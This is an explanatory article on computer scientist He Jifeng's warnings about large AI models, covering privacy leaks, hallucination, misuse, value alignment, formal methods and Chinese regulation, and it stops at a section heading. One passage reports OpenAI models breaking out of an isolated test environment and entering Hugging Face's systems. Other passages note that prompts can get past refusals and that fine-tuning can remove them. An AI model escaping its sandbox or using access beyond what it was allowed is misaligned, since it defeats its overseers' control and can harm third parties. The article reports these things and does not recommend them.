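# He Jifeng on the risks of large AI models: hallucination, privacy, misuse and loss of control

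## Who is He Jifeng, and why does he think large models bring new dangers?

He Jifeng (何积丰, born August 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist who mainly studies the mathematics of correct software. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use in late 2022, he has also warned in public about large models, the technology behind them. A large model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of data that can do many different tasks. Most of the discussion concerns language models, which generate text. His worries include leaks of personal data, false answers and deliberate misuse. In 2023 he proposed value alignment as the remedy, which means trying to make a system's goals agree with human values.

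He Jifeng graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1965 and taught for the next twenty years at East China Normal University, also in Shanghai. From 1984 to 1998 he was a senior research fellow in Oxford University's Programming Research Group, where he worked with Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the study of program correctness. Their book *Unifying Theories of Programming* came out in 1998, the year he moved to the United Nations University's software institute in Macau. In 2005 he returned to Shanghai, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member. He has been a professor at East China Normal University since 1986 and a distinguished professor at Tongji University since 2019.

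### Formal methods

The techniques he worked on at Oxford go by the name of formal methods. They are ways of proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Testing tries a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. *Unifying Theories of Programming* treats program and specification alike as logical formulas about what an observer could see before and after the program runs. Write x for the value of a variable beforehand and x′ for its value afterwards. A program that adds one to x is then the formula x′ = x + 1, and a specification that asks only for x to grow is the formula x′ > x. The program is correct if the first formula implies the second for every possible value:

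(x′ = x + 1) ⇒ (x′ > x), for all x and x′

This holds for every whole number, which no finite series of tests could have established. But a proof can mislead if its assumptions are wrong. A real computer stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, so adding one to the largest can wrap round to a negative number, and the program would then fail its specification. Hoare and He extended the same treatment from simple step-by-step programs to programs that run in parallel and exchange messages, so that one notion of correctness would cover them all.

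### How developers make a large model

Developers produce a large model's behaviour by training, rather than by writing it down in this way. In the first stage, pretraining, they split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Predicting tokens well requires grammar, a great many facts and some ability to reason, so this one task can produce a system that translates, writes code and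 summarises contracts.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its output. After that the parameters normally stay fixed. When a user types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Developers can also connect the model to tools, so that its output runs programs or sends messages. Such a system is usually called an agent.

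Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, said at a forum in Beijing in July 2026 that a model's behaviour reflects statistical features of internet text, not human values that the model formed for itself (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, "AI safety risks stand out").

Large models are difficult for a specialist in formal methods because no formula like x′ > x expresses "answer any question truthfully and do no harm", so there is no full specification to prove the network correct against. This explanation is an inference from He Jifeng's field; the press reports of his speeches do not attribute it to him.

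### Trustworthy AI

He Jifeng calls for trustworthy AI (可信人工智能), meaning AI that is reliable, safe, explainable, fair and protective of privacy, and whose makers can show that it is. In a commentary for Science and Technology Daily, *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* ("Trustworthiness will be AI's next deciding point"), Wang Chun (2026) credits him with proposing the idea as early as 2017. Wang was writing nine years later and doesn't mention a specific occasion or text, so the date is not very certain.

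According to Wang, He Jifeng holds that AI should not be a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow, and that declaring trustworthiness as a principle is not enough. On this account, developers should build it into every stage of research and development, and use formal methods together with alignment techniques to add safety mechanisms early. Wang does not explain how formal methods would apply to a network without a full specification. He Jifeng may mean them for the parts that do have one, such as the code a model writes or the software that limits what an agent is allowed to access.

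In a speech in October 2026, he said that AI systems should be explainable, verifiable and traceable, according to Yangchengpai's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026) ("Academician He Jifeng on three abilities for the AI era"). An explainable system lets people understand why it gave a certain output. A verifiable system lets them check the output or the system itself against a requirement. A traceable system lets them work back from a failure to its cause and to whoever is responsible. Verifiability and traceability would be familiar to any engineer of railway signals or aircraft software. Explainability is the hardest of the three for a large model, because people can inspect the model's parameters but learn almost nothing from them.

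### His speeches on large models

Press reports fix the date of two speeches in which he discussed the dangers. He has probably given others.

- 7 September 2023, Shanghai: the opening day of the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a financial technology event at the Huangpu World Expo Park. The fuller record is a summary of a few paragraphs by Xu Jinghui (2023), in *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能* ("AI changes life and opens possibilities for research"), which Wenhui Daily printed the next day. In English, SHINE's *Shanghai hosts flagship financial technology event* (2023) has two sentences on him.
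- 30 October 2026: a session on AI at the World Laureates Forum, for which the report names no city. Yangchengpai, the news app of the Yangcheng Evening News group, published a summary on 1 November. Most of it concerns what students should learn now that AI can do work that once took trained researchers.

All three reports are summaries, and only the two Chinese ones quote any of his words. The two accounts of the 2023 speech differ in what they include. Xu reports an argument about why large models differ from earlier AI, an image for their risks, and a description of two training methods. SHINE has none of these, but it does mention the collection and use of personal information without consent, which Xu leaves out. Both report him as saying that the models' ability to generate content makes privacy harder to protect, and that alignment is the answer. These two points are therefore the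 best supported, although the sources are not wholly independent, because both publications belong to the Shanghai United Media Group, which SHINE lists among the members of the conference's organising committee.

Of the things only Xu reports, the image is a direct quotation, but the argument about earlier AI is a paraphrase, so its emphasis may be Xu's too. Reports of this kind are fair evidence of which subjects a speaker raised, poor evidence of how firmly he held a view or what qualifications he added, and very weak evidence of what he left out. Xu had to fit several prominent speakers into one article, so the speech may well have covered dangers that the article doesn't mention.

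Soon after summarising He Jifeng, Wang comments that a system based on statistical prediction can never be fully accurate and that agents may always behave unpredictably. These sound like claims He Jifeng might make, but Wang does not attribute them to him.

### The dark jungle

When He Jifeng spoke in September 2023, large models had been in public view for less than a year. Xu quotes him as comparing the situation to "living in an early dark jungle", where people feel that risks lie in ambush everywhere but cannot see them clearly. In Xu's paraphrase, he gives two reasons why large models differ essentially from earlier AI in safety. They show the abilities of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, and they have moved quickly into every setting of work and daily life. His main example was privacy, and he likened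 the remedy, alignment, to the spell that restrains the Monkey King in the Chinese classic.

He Jifeng's premise about general abilities was a strong claim in 2023. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024) ("Large models, both good and evil"), the introduction to a special issue of a Chinese computing journal, cites GPT-4's human-level results on many professional and academic examinations but states that the models of the time had not reached artificial general intelligence. His premise holds if it means breadth, which is all his argument needs. The maker of a spam filter can list its tasks and test it on them, but the maker of a general model can't, because users choose the tasks after release. Breadth also helps people with bad intentions, who no longer need a purpose-built system or the skill to make one. Chen Bing (2023) observed in Xinmin Weekly in July that AI's abilities were rising sharply while the skill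 needed to use it was falling fast.

A model with general abilities can cause damage even if few people use it. Zhao and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had admitted shortly before the Beijing forum. During an internal evaluation, its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A narrow system such as a spam filter could not have done this, however many people used it.

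Wide use is also dangerous because it multiplies whatever faults a model already has. *亦正亦邪大模型* likens large models to the databases of earlier computing, a common base on which other applications are built. If so, one fault in the base can appear in a bank's help desk and a hospital's record system at the same time. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on trustworthy large models by SenseTime and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also states that risks became prominent as applications grew in number and variety. It lists security holes, privacy leaks, vulnerability to attack, bias, and infringement and abuse. SenseTime is an AI company, and Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed to the report, so these concerns come from within the industry. But none of the listed risks requires a general model. A face-recognition system in every railway station would also leak data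 and treat some groups worse than others.

Some of the dangers are older than large models. Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016, and in less than 24 hours users had taught it to produce antisemitic, racist and sexist remarks. This was more than six years before ChatGPT, though Chen could leave the impression that Tay came later by telling the story directly after a passage on ChatGPT's arrival in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The image classifiers and credit-scoring systems of the 2010s were also biased and opaque.

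So "essential difference" is too strong for harmful output, bias and opacity, because large models made these existing problems larger and more common. It fits better where the range of tasks is too wide to test, and where an agent acts in ways its makers did not intend. The two premises are also less separate than Xu's summary suggests. Companies put large models into so many products because one model can do many different tasks. Large models were new in being both widespread and versatile. Earlier systems might be one or the other, though versatile ones were much rarer.

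In Beijing in July 2026, Chen Xiaoping, who heads the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, described AI risks, some of which depend on this combination. According to Zhao and colleagues, he said that joining opaque generative models to agents that can act makes risks to production safety constant and makes it less clear who is responsible. He also warned that failures of AI-run infrastructure could become public disasters. That could happen only if a model were capable enough to run the infrastructure and someone had deployed it there.

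He Jifeng's image also implies that people cannot see the risks clearly, and this part has held up well. At the same forum, Zeng Yi said that his team had catalogued 176 types of harmful human behaviour and had so far found fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng concluded that many risks had yet to appear. The count does not prove this, since models may lack many of the other behaviours. But nobody can currently tell with much confidence whether a behaviour is absent or dormant, and that uncertainty is close to what He Jifeng was describing. His word "early" suggests that he expected people to see the risks more clearly in time. In October 2026, Yangchengpai reports, he was still insisting that AI should never be a black box, and he added that the damage from misuse will grow as the systems become more capable.

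## How do large models endanger privacy, and would his remedy protect it?

As Xu summarises it, He Jifeng's argument about privacy in September 2023 ran roughly as follows:

1. The general abilities and rapid spread of large models create new privacy problems.
2. These problems can arise while developers train a model and also while people use it.
3. Users may face a dilemma: "either lose privacy or lose the service".
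4. Because the models generate content, personal data can leak in more varied ways and is harder to protect.
5. Developers therefore need alignment.

SHINE also reports his remark about consent. Neither report explains how a leak happens, so the mechanisms below come from other people. The review *Privacy dilemmas and opportunities in large language models* names leakage of training data, leakage of prompts and the inference of sensitive information, which fit his steps fairly well. He may have returned to the subject since, but Yangchengpai's summary of his October 2026 speech does not mention privacy. Wang Chun lists data security among that forum's topics but does not link it to He Jifeng.

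### Leaks from training data

A model memorises a passage from its training data when it stores the passage closely enough to reproduce it. Developers train the network to predict text, with a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct text. Suppose a web page gives someone's name and an eight-digit phone number. Grammar and general knowledge don't help to predict the digits, so at first the network can do no better than give each a probability of one in ten. The penalty is about 2.3 per digit, or 18.4 for the whole number, and the network can lower it only by storing the digits in its parameters. One appearance usually changes the parameters little, but every further copy pushes them the same way, so the model is most likely to reproduce word for word the text that many sites repeat.

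In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this for books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter novel, that probability was above one half for passages covering about 42% of the book. A famous novel is close to the worst case, and the models had memorised far less of most other books. A private person's address normally appears on only a few pages, so the figure can't be applied to personal data.

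A company has trouble removing a fact from a model's parameters. Li Guijie (2026), in *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* ("As AI swallows masses of personal data, privacy faces a new test"), reports a discussion of this problem at a forum in Jinan in September. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that privacy law developed around databases. A company can find and delete a person's row in a database, but a model has no such row. According to Zhi, a model may still reproduce personal information in conversation after developers have removed the original training data. Shao Hua, who works on information security at the video platform Kuaishou, said that permissions can control who opens a document, but it is hard to predict where information will go once a model has absorbed it.

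### What users type

Most people use a large model that runs on a company's computers. Ye, Luo and colleagues point out in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* that these users have to upload their prompts, along with any document they want translated or summarised, even if it is private. A hospital that wants a summary of a patient's record must send the record. This is probably the plainest case of the choice He Jifeng describes between privacy and service, though Xu gives no example.

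The text doesn't enter the model during the chat. But the company may keep it in logs, where an employee or an intruder could read it, and may later train another model on it. Qi Tao, Wang Huili and colleagues (2026), in *面向在线生成式人工智能服务的隐私保护方法* ("Privacy protection for online generative AI services"), state that platforms usually collect user data for further training. The new model may then memorise one user's private details and repeat them to others.

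Lin Xiuchun, who founded the data security start-up Jinghua Misuan, believes that non-paying users are the most exposed. Lin told People's Daily Online (2026), in *当AI成为“伙伴”，如何守住数据安全底线？* ("When AI becomes a partner, how do we keep data safe?"), that companies use their data to train the next model, build profiles and target advertising. Lin sells an alternative, so has an interest in making free services sound alarming. But concern about retention also comes from large platforms. At the Jinan forum, Yu Quan, data security director at the payment service Alipay, said that users often hand over information without clearly noticing, and that designers should decide from the start which conversations to keep.

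### Consent and the choice between privacy and service

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. Its best-known ground for handling personal data is consent. Consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and people can withdraw it. A company needs fresh consent if its purpose for handling the data changes, and separate consent for sensitive information such as health records, financial accounts and movements. The law also allows some handling without consent, for instance where a contract with the person requires it, or where the information is lawfully public and the use is reasonable.

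Article 16 bears directly on He Jifeng's dilemma because it forbids a company to refuse someone a product or service for withholding or withdrawing consent, unless the company needs the data to provide it. A cloud model can't summarise a file it never receives, so the exception presumably covers reading the file. It presumably doesn't cover training the next model on the file, because the summary doesn't depend on that training. The article's wording therefore seems to imply that users should be able to keep their chats out of training without losing the service, although they must still trust the company with the file. Companies could dispute what counts as necessary.

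For data gathered from the web, consent is much harder to get. Gai Weilin, deputy general manager of Chang'an Communication Technology, said in Jinan that it isn't realistic to ask every person whose data appears in a web-scale collection, and that separate consent for sensitive data is harder still. The law also requires companies to collect only the minimum they need for a stated purpose, but Gai said the aims of training are too open-ended to fix that minimum in advance. Developers can try to rely on the rule about public information, but it does not obviously cover gossip or leaked documents.

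Two officials of Shanghai's internet regulator, Shi Min and Yang Haijun (2024), had already examined the same two principles in *大语言模型数据隐私保护的难点与探索* ("Difficulties and explorations in data privacy protection for large language models"), and expected some difficulties to remain in practice. Agents add another difficulty. Wang Limei of China University of Political Science and Law said in Jinan that an agent keeps breaking its task into new parts, so permission given once at the start may not fit what it does later. Lawyers and companies therefore still faced the consent problem three years after He Jifeng raised it in 2023.

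### Inference from harmless text

The fourth step of his argument is that generation makes leaks more varied. A stolen database exposes what someone put into it, but a large model can also work out facts that nobody wrote down. Suppose a person's posts mention night shifts at a hospital, twins and an unusual breed of dog, and each detail fits one in 200 people in a city of 24 million. If the details are independent, about three people fit all of them (24,000,000 ÷ 200³). A patient investigator could always have done this, but a model makes it easy to do for thousands of people.

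Shao warned in Jinan about this kind of combination, in which fragments that look safe separately add up to something sensitive. Wang Limei noted that better re-identification keeps raising the legal standard for anonymising data, and that records a company has stripped of names can become personal information again. Leaks are also harder to catch because a model can paraphrase or translate a private fact, and a filter that looks for the original words will miss it.

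### What alignment can and cannot protect

Alignment training can teach a model to decline when someone asks for a stranger's home address. Developers can also train models to make subtler judgments, such as which details from an inbox an assistant may pass on. Techwalker's *滑铁卢大学与ServiceNow如何让AI学会保护你的隐私* (2026) ("How Waterloo and ServiceNow teach AI to protect your privacy") reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and the software company ServiceNow worked that year on training models to protect privacy. The article focuses on assistants with access to people's calendars, email and bank accounts.

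But a refusal changes only the output. The data may still be in the parameters, unusual prompts sometimes get past the refusal, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train the refusal away. Alignment also doesn't determine what data a company collects. In Xu's account, He Jifeng defined an aligned system as one that agrees with human values and fits the interests and expectations of its designers. It may well be in a designer's interest to keep every conversation. If separate software writes the logs, even a model with excellent values cannot control whether conversations are kept.

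*主体协同、全域治理* (2025) ("Coordinated actors, whole-domain governance") gives some idea of how much privacy risk arises outside the model. The researchers coded Chinese and foreign literature and laws, and sorted the privacy risks of language models into 33 factors under five headings: privacy policies, internal governance, technical security, user behaviour and outside regulation. Alignment mostly concerns technical security, though it may have some effect on user behaviour. The count does not measure how often each factor leads to a leak, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the harm alignment would prevent.

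That share could be large. Most people who might learn a stranger's address from a chatbot are not skilled attackers. They type a plain question, and a refusal is usually enough to stop them. Alignment also helps against inference, where cleaning the training data does little. If a user pastes in someone's posts and asks where that person lives, the clues are all in the prompt, so training the model to decline is one of the few defences left. He Jifeng's remedy therefore deals fairly well with the danger he thought new, the model's ability to generate, but hardly addresses the collection and storage of data.

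### Remedies that act on the data

The simplest protection is to remove personal data before training. Software can find identity numbers, phone numbers and addresses and delete or replace them, but it is much worse at finding facts without a fixed format, such as a sentence about a neighbour's illness. Filters for prompts have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues note that these filters must recognise sensitive text accurately, and that training them to do so usually takes many labelled examples, which can themselves create a leak. Their system, PrivateAI, trains local filters under privacy protection on sensitive data spread across users' devices, and improves those filters with knowledge extracted from a large cloud model.

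Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data after training. Retraining the model without the data is sure to work, but it costs far too much to do for every request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the unwanted material. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal remained. When the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, which shows that much of the knowledge had never been removed. This matters for the right to deletion in the Personal Information Protection Law. Where deletion is technically difficult, the law requires a company to stop all handling of the data except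 storage and necessary security measures, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the model in service.

Local deployment means running the model on an organisation's own computers, so that prompts never reach the supplier. The idea was already familiar before He Jifeng's speech. In June 2023, Wenhui Daily (2023) printed a discussion in which a telecoms worker asked how to protect privacy at a company that bans ChatGPT. The heading recommended a private network. An organisation that can afford the hardware largely avoids having to choose between privacy and service, but local deployment does nothing about what the model memorised before it was installed. Lin's company instead encrypts files on the user's device and has the model compute on them without decrypting them. Lin says this keeps the data hidden from both hackers and the supplier. However, computing on encrypted data is usually much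 slower.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained model does. Let D be a set of training data, D′ the same set without one person's data, and S any set of possible results. A training procedure M meets the limit if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that training gives nearly the same results with or without the person. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers achieve this by changing how they update the parameters. They calculate the adjustment that each training example calls for, cap its size, add the capped adjustments together and mix in random noise. The cap stops any one example from having much effect, and the noise hides most of the effect that remains.

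Suppose someone studies the finished model to find out whether developers used a certain person's data. If we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply the odds that they did by at most e^ε. A 50% guess means odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 2, those odds can rise to at most e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 7.4/8.4, or about 88%. With ε = 0.1, they can rise only to about 1.105 to 1, or 52.5%. If the initial guess is 1%, ε = 2 lets it rise to no more than about 7%. Real attackers usually learn less than these limits allow.

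In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. When Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, they found no detectable sign that it had memorised the next 50. But training it this way made the model less capable. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored about 11%, against about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

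VaultGemma's guarantee also covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If ten sequences contain facts about the same person, the limit on the odds grows from e² to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which gives no protection. To protect someone whose details appear all over the web, developers would have to group the data by person, which is difficult when the text comes from many sites.

The press reports credit He Jifeng with proposing alignment and, in Wang Chun's 2026 account, formal methods, but not any of these remedies. Differential privacy would suit that combination well because, unlike "do no harm", it is an exact specification, and a specialist in formal methods could try to prove that a training program meets it. This connection is inferred from his field, and none of the reports attributes it to him.

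## What does he say about false output, harmful content and misuse?

He Jifeng offered alignment as an answer to both privacy leaks and misuse, which is a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm. According to Xu, He said in September 2023 that alignment, like the spell on the Monkey King, could ensure that the technology "will not be used at will". Xu's article contains no remarks by him on hallucination, which is fluent but false or unsupported output that the user did not ask for.

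He came closer to the subject of false output in October 2026, when, according to Yangchengpai, he warned that AI output that looks fluent but contains flaws easily misleads people who lack solid basic knowledge. The summary doesn't attribute the word "hallucination" to him, and he proposed education rather than alignment as the remedy. He said basic knowledge now serves as an "inner yardstick" for checking AI output. He recommended that students practise debugging and fault injection, which means deliberately planting faults in a system, so that they learn to find defects below a smooth surface. For misuse, he called for technical and governance safeguards and a way to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.

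Wang Chun lists hallucination among the problems speakers raised at the same forum, but does not attribute the point to He Jifeng. The reports of these speeches contain nothing from him on harmful content as a separate subject, though he may have discussed both topics elsewhere.

### What the user wanted

False output, harmful content and misuse overlap, but a remedy for one can be useless against another. Asking what the user wanted helps to tell them apart.

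A researcher may ask in good faith for papers on a treatment, and the model may cite one that doesn't exist. In May 2026 The Lancet published a letter on AI-fabricated references, which Lin Zichen (2026) covered for National Business Daily in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). According to the headline, such references nearly fooled a leading scientist. Refusing to discuss the treatment wouldn't help, because the user and the developer both want a true answer. The remedy is for the model to admit when it doesn't know and for someone to check the reference.

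A chatbot's answer to an innocent question can also injure the person who asked. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk analysis and response strategies of large language models for security governance"), describe a study that Wahram Andrikyan and colleagues published in 2024. It tested a search engine's chatbot from 2023 with ten questions on each of 50 common prescription drugs. Experts rated only 20 of the 500 answers for harm, and the researchers had picked those 20 because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky. Jia, Zhang and colleagues misread the study when they state that 42% of the 500 answers could have led to mild or moderate harm, and 22% to severe harm or death. The study shows that the chatbot gave some dangerous answers, but not how often.

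Fact-checking would have caught many of these answers, but accurate advice can also be harmful. The standard dose of a painkiller may be correct for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease who didn't mention it. The model then needs to consider the consequences of its answer and ask about the person's health or send them to a pharmacist.

Misuse is different because the user wants the harmful output. If someone asks for a forged bank statement to get a loan, a more accurate model only makes a better forgery. The model has to refuse, but the user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, so others need defences too. SHINE's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* reports that Tang Qi of the company IntSig described software for detecting doctored photos, screenshots and bank statements at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023.

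A model receives the words of a request but not the intention behind it. A worried parent and a poisoner can both ask how much of a medicine is fatal. If one in 10,000 people who ask means harm, refusing to answer turns away 9,999 honest people to stop one. Refusal is not justified for a fact printed on the packet, but it probably is for instructions to make a nerve agent.

Jia and colleagues divide 523 recorded cases from 2021 to 2024 along similar lines. In 255, the problem arose inside the model without malicious interference, and in 268 an outsider caused it on purpose. The nearly even split depends partly on which papers and incidents they collected, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. They want live checks against authoritative sources to counter hallucination in medicine and law. Against attackers, they want software that detects malicious intent, strict limits on what a model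 can access, and monitoring for unusual use.

He Jifeng's comparison to the Monkey King's spell fits misuse less well than he suggests, because in the story the spell controls the Monkey King but not the monk who recites it. An aligned model may refuse to help a fraudster, but a fraudster with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. The safeguards and traceable responsibility he called for in 2026 suit the problem better, because they also apply to the people using the model.

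### Why models hallucinate

In 2025 Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues gave two causes of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. One arises in pretraining, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

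The other cause is the way developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers compare models on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is

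p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. Answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. More generally, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes t the break-even confidence level. Kalai and his colleagues propose stating t in the test's instructions so that the model can adjust its caution.

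OpenAI's article accompanying the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts the older model slightly ahead. With 3 points off for each error, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

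This scoring can help only if a model can tell when it is unsure. At the 2023 conference where He Jifeng spoke, the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan said ChatGPT cannot. Xu quotes him as saying that ChatGPT is completely unable to answer when asked whether it is sure of what it has just written. People are good at communicating uncertainty, he said, but ChatGPT cannot quantify it.

Jordan was right about ChatGPT but too pessimistic about the technology behind it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published six months earlier, had shown that after pretraining the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, though later training weakened the match. The model therefore contained useful information about uncertainty, but ChatGPT expressed it badly. The SimpleQA results show some progress since then, though gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong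 on more than half of the questions it attempted.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can ever be eliminated. Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang (2026) argue in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值* ("Characteristics, disputed effects and potential value of large-model hallucination") that it can't, because a system based on probability always leaves some uncertainty. Kalai and his colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, although few people would want it. Kalai and his colleagues seem right that hallucination is avoidable in principle, since a model can be uncertain without making a claim. In practice, how far it can be reduced depends on how often users will accept "I don't know".

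Yu and colleagues also recommend adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They would lower it for news reports and raise it for brainstorming. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, setting T to 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. Lowering the temperature helps if the more likely token is right, but makes the model repeat the same mistake more consistently if it is wrong.

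### Retrieval and human checking

With retrieval, the software first searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it stored in training. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025. Legal research tools that used retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without it. The tools dated from 2024, and current ones probably do better. Some of the remaining errors were subtler, with the tool citing a real case that didn't support the claim.

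A test of 37 Chinese and American models by Jiang Zhenhui, Lu Yi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong helps explain why retrieval works. Their paper, *警惕AI"信口开河"* ("Beware of AI talking nonsense"), distinguishes between errors about the world and departures from the context the user supplied. The models were generally better at keeping to the context. Retrieval uses that strength by turning a question about the world into a question about a passage in the prompt. GPT-5 came first, but several newer generations have since replaced it, so the ranking is out of date.

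He Jifeng's remedy is human checking, but how well it works depends on who does it. An engineer who has practised finding planted faults may spot a flaw in a design, but a patient usually can't spot an error in an answer about a prescription. Jia and colleagues note that such answers read fluently and look professional. His advice therefore works best for students and specialists, and most people will need answers to be checked before they see them.

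### Can proof methods help?

He Jifeng's field already has tools that catch errors in fluent text when that text is code or mathematics. DeepTech (2026), in *AI写代码谁来兜底？* ("Who backs up AI-written code?"), describes the AI-assisted formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had recently released. The proof was far too long for a person to read through, but a proof checker verified its logic within a day. Such a checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones, so convincing writing doesn't affect the result.

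Most factual claims have no formal specification to check against. A program can look up whether a cited paper exists, but no proof will show that the paper supports the sentence citing it, or that a drug is safe for a particular patient. He Jifeng may hope for more from formal methods, since Wang reports that he recommends them, along with alignment, for "knowledge understanding" too. These limits are an inference from how proofs work, not a view that the press reports attribute to him.

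Joseph Sifakis, another specialist in verification, shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a technique that automatically searches a system's possible states for errors. In an interview with Wu Yuli (2026), *图灵奖得主希发基思* ("Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he said that the self-driving industry still lacks an adequate scientific method for judging whether its systems are safe, and that a sequence of manoeuvres is not necessarily reliable even if each one has been proved reliable. The questions people put to a chatbot lack even the limits that physics and traffic law place on road traffic.

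### Chinese rules and his view of regulation

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, about three weeks before He Jifeng's speech on alignment. They cover services offered to the public in China. The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

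The measures treat harmful content and misuse separately. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, and must also keep records and report it. The banned content includes incitement to overthrow the state as well as violence and obscenity, so "harmful" here has a political meaning and covers much more than dangerous medical advice.

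Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content. Content that could mislead the public needs a label that people can see or hear. Generated files also need a hidden label in their metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and alert their users. This supports the traceability that He Jifeng wants, but a screenshot loses the metadata, so someone forging a bank statement could take one to remove the hidden label. Labels also show only where content came from, so a correctly labelled answer about a drug can still be wrong.

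The press reports do not record his opinion of either set of rules. In July 2023, about a week before the government published the interim measures, he listed "system traceability and accountability" and "legal ethics" among the requirements of trustworthy AI, according to SHINE. His October 2026 remarks on governance are similarly general. Sifakis was more specific in his interview with Wu, calling for independent regulators to judge safety and for developers to answer for the harm their systems cause, even when a system acted autonomously. He Jifeng's call to trace responsibility is compatible with that, but it is unclear from Yangchengpai's summary whether he would hold the developer, the company that deploys the model or the user responsible.

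## Can value alignment keep a large model under human control?

According to Xu Jinghui's report, He Jifeng defined alignment in September 2023 as making a system's goals agree with human values, so that the system fits its designers' interests and expectations and has no unintended harmful consequences. SHINE's version defines it as creating systems that meet the needs and expectations of "people" and doesn't mention designers. One of the reporters may have changed his words, and the difference matters when designers and users want different things.

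He Jifeng then compared AI to the Monkey King and alignment to the monk's band-tightening spell. In the novel *Journey to the West*, the Monkey King is a powerful rebel who has to protect a monk on a pilgrimage, and the monk can subdue him with a spell that painfully tightens a metal band around his head. The spell punishes him from outside without changing what he wants, whereas alignment training changes the model's parameters and therefore what the model tends to do. The training works even when nobody is watching, but if it fails, it gives people no separate way to subdue the model. Successful training is more like the end of the novel, when the Monkey King becomes a Buddha and the band vanishes.

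### Training on people's ratings
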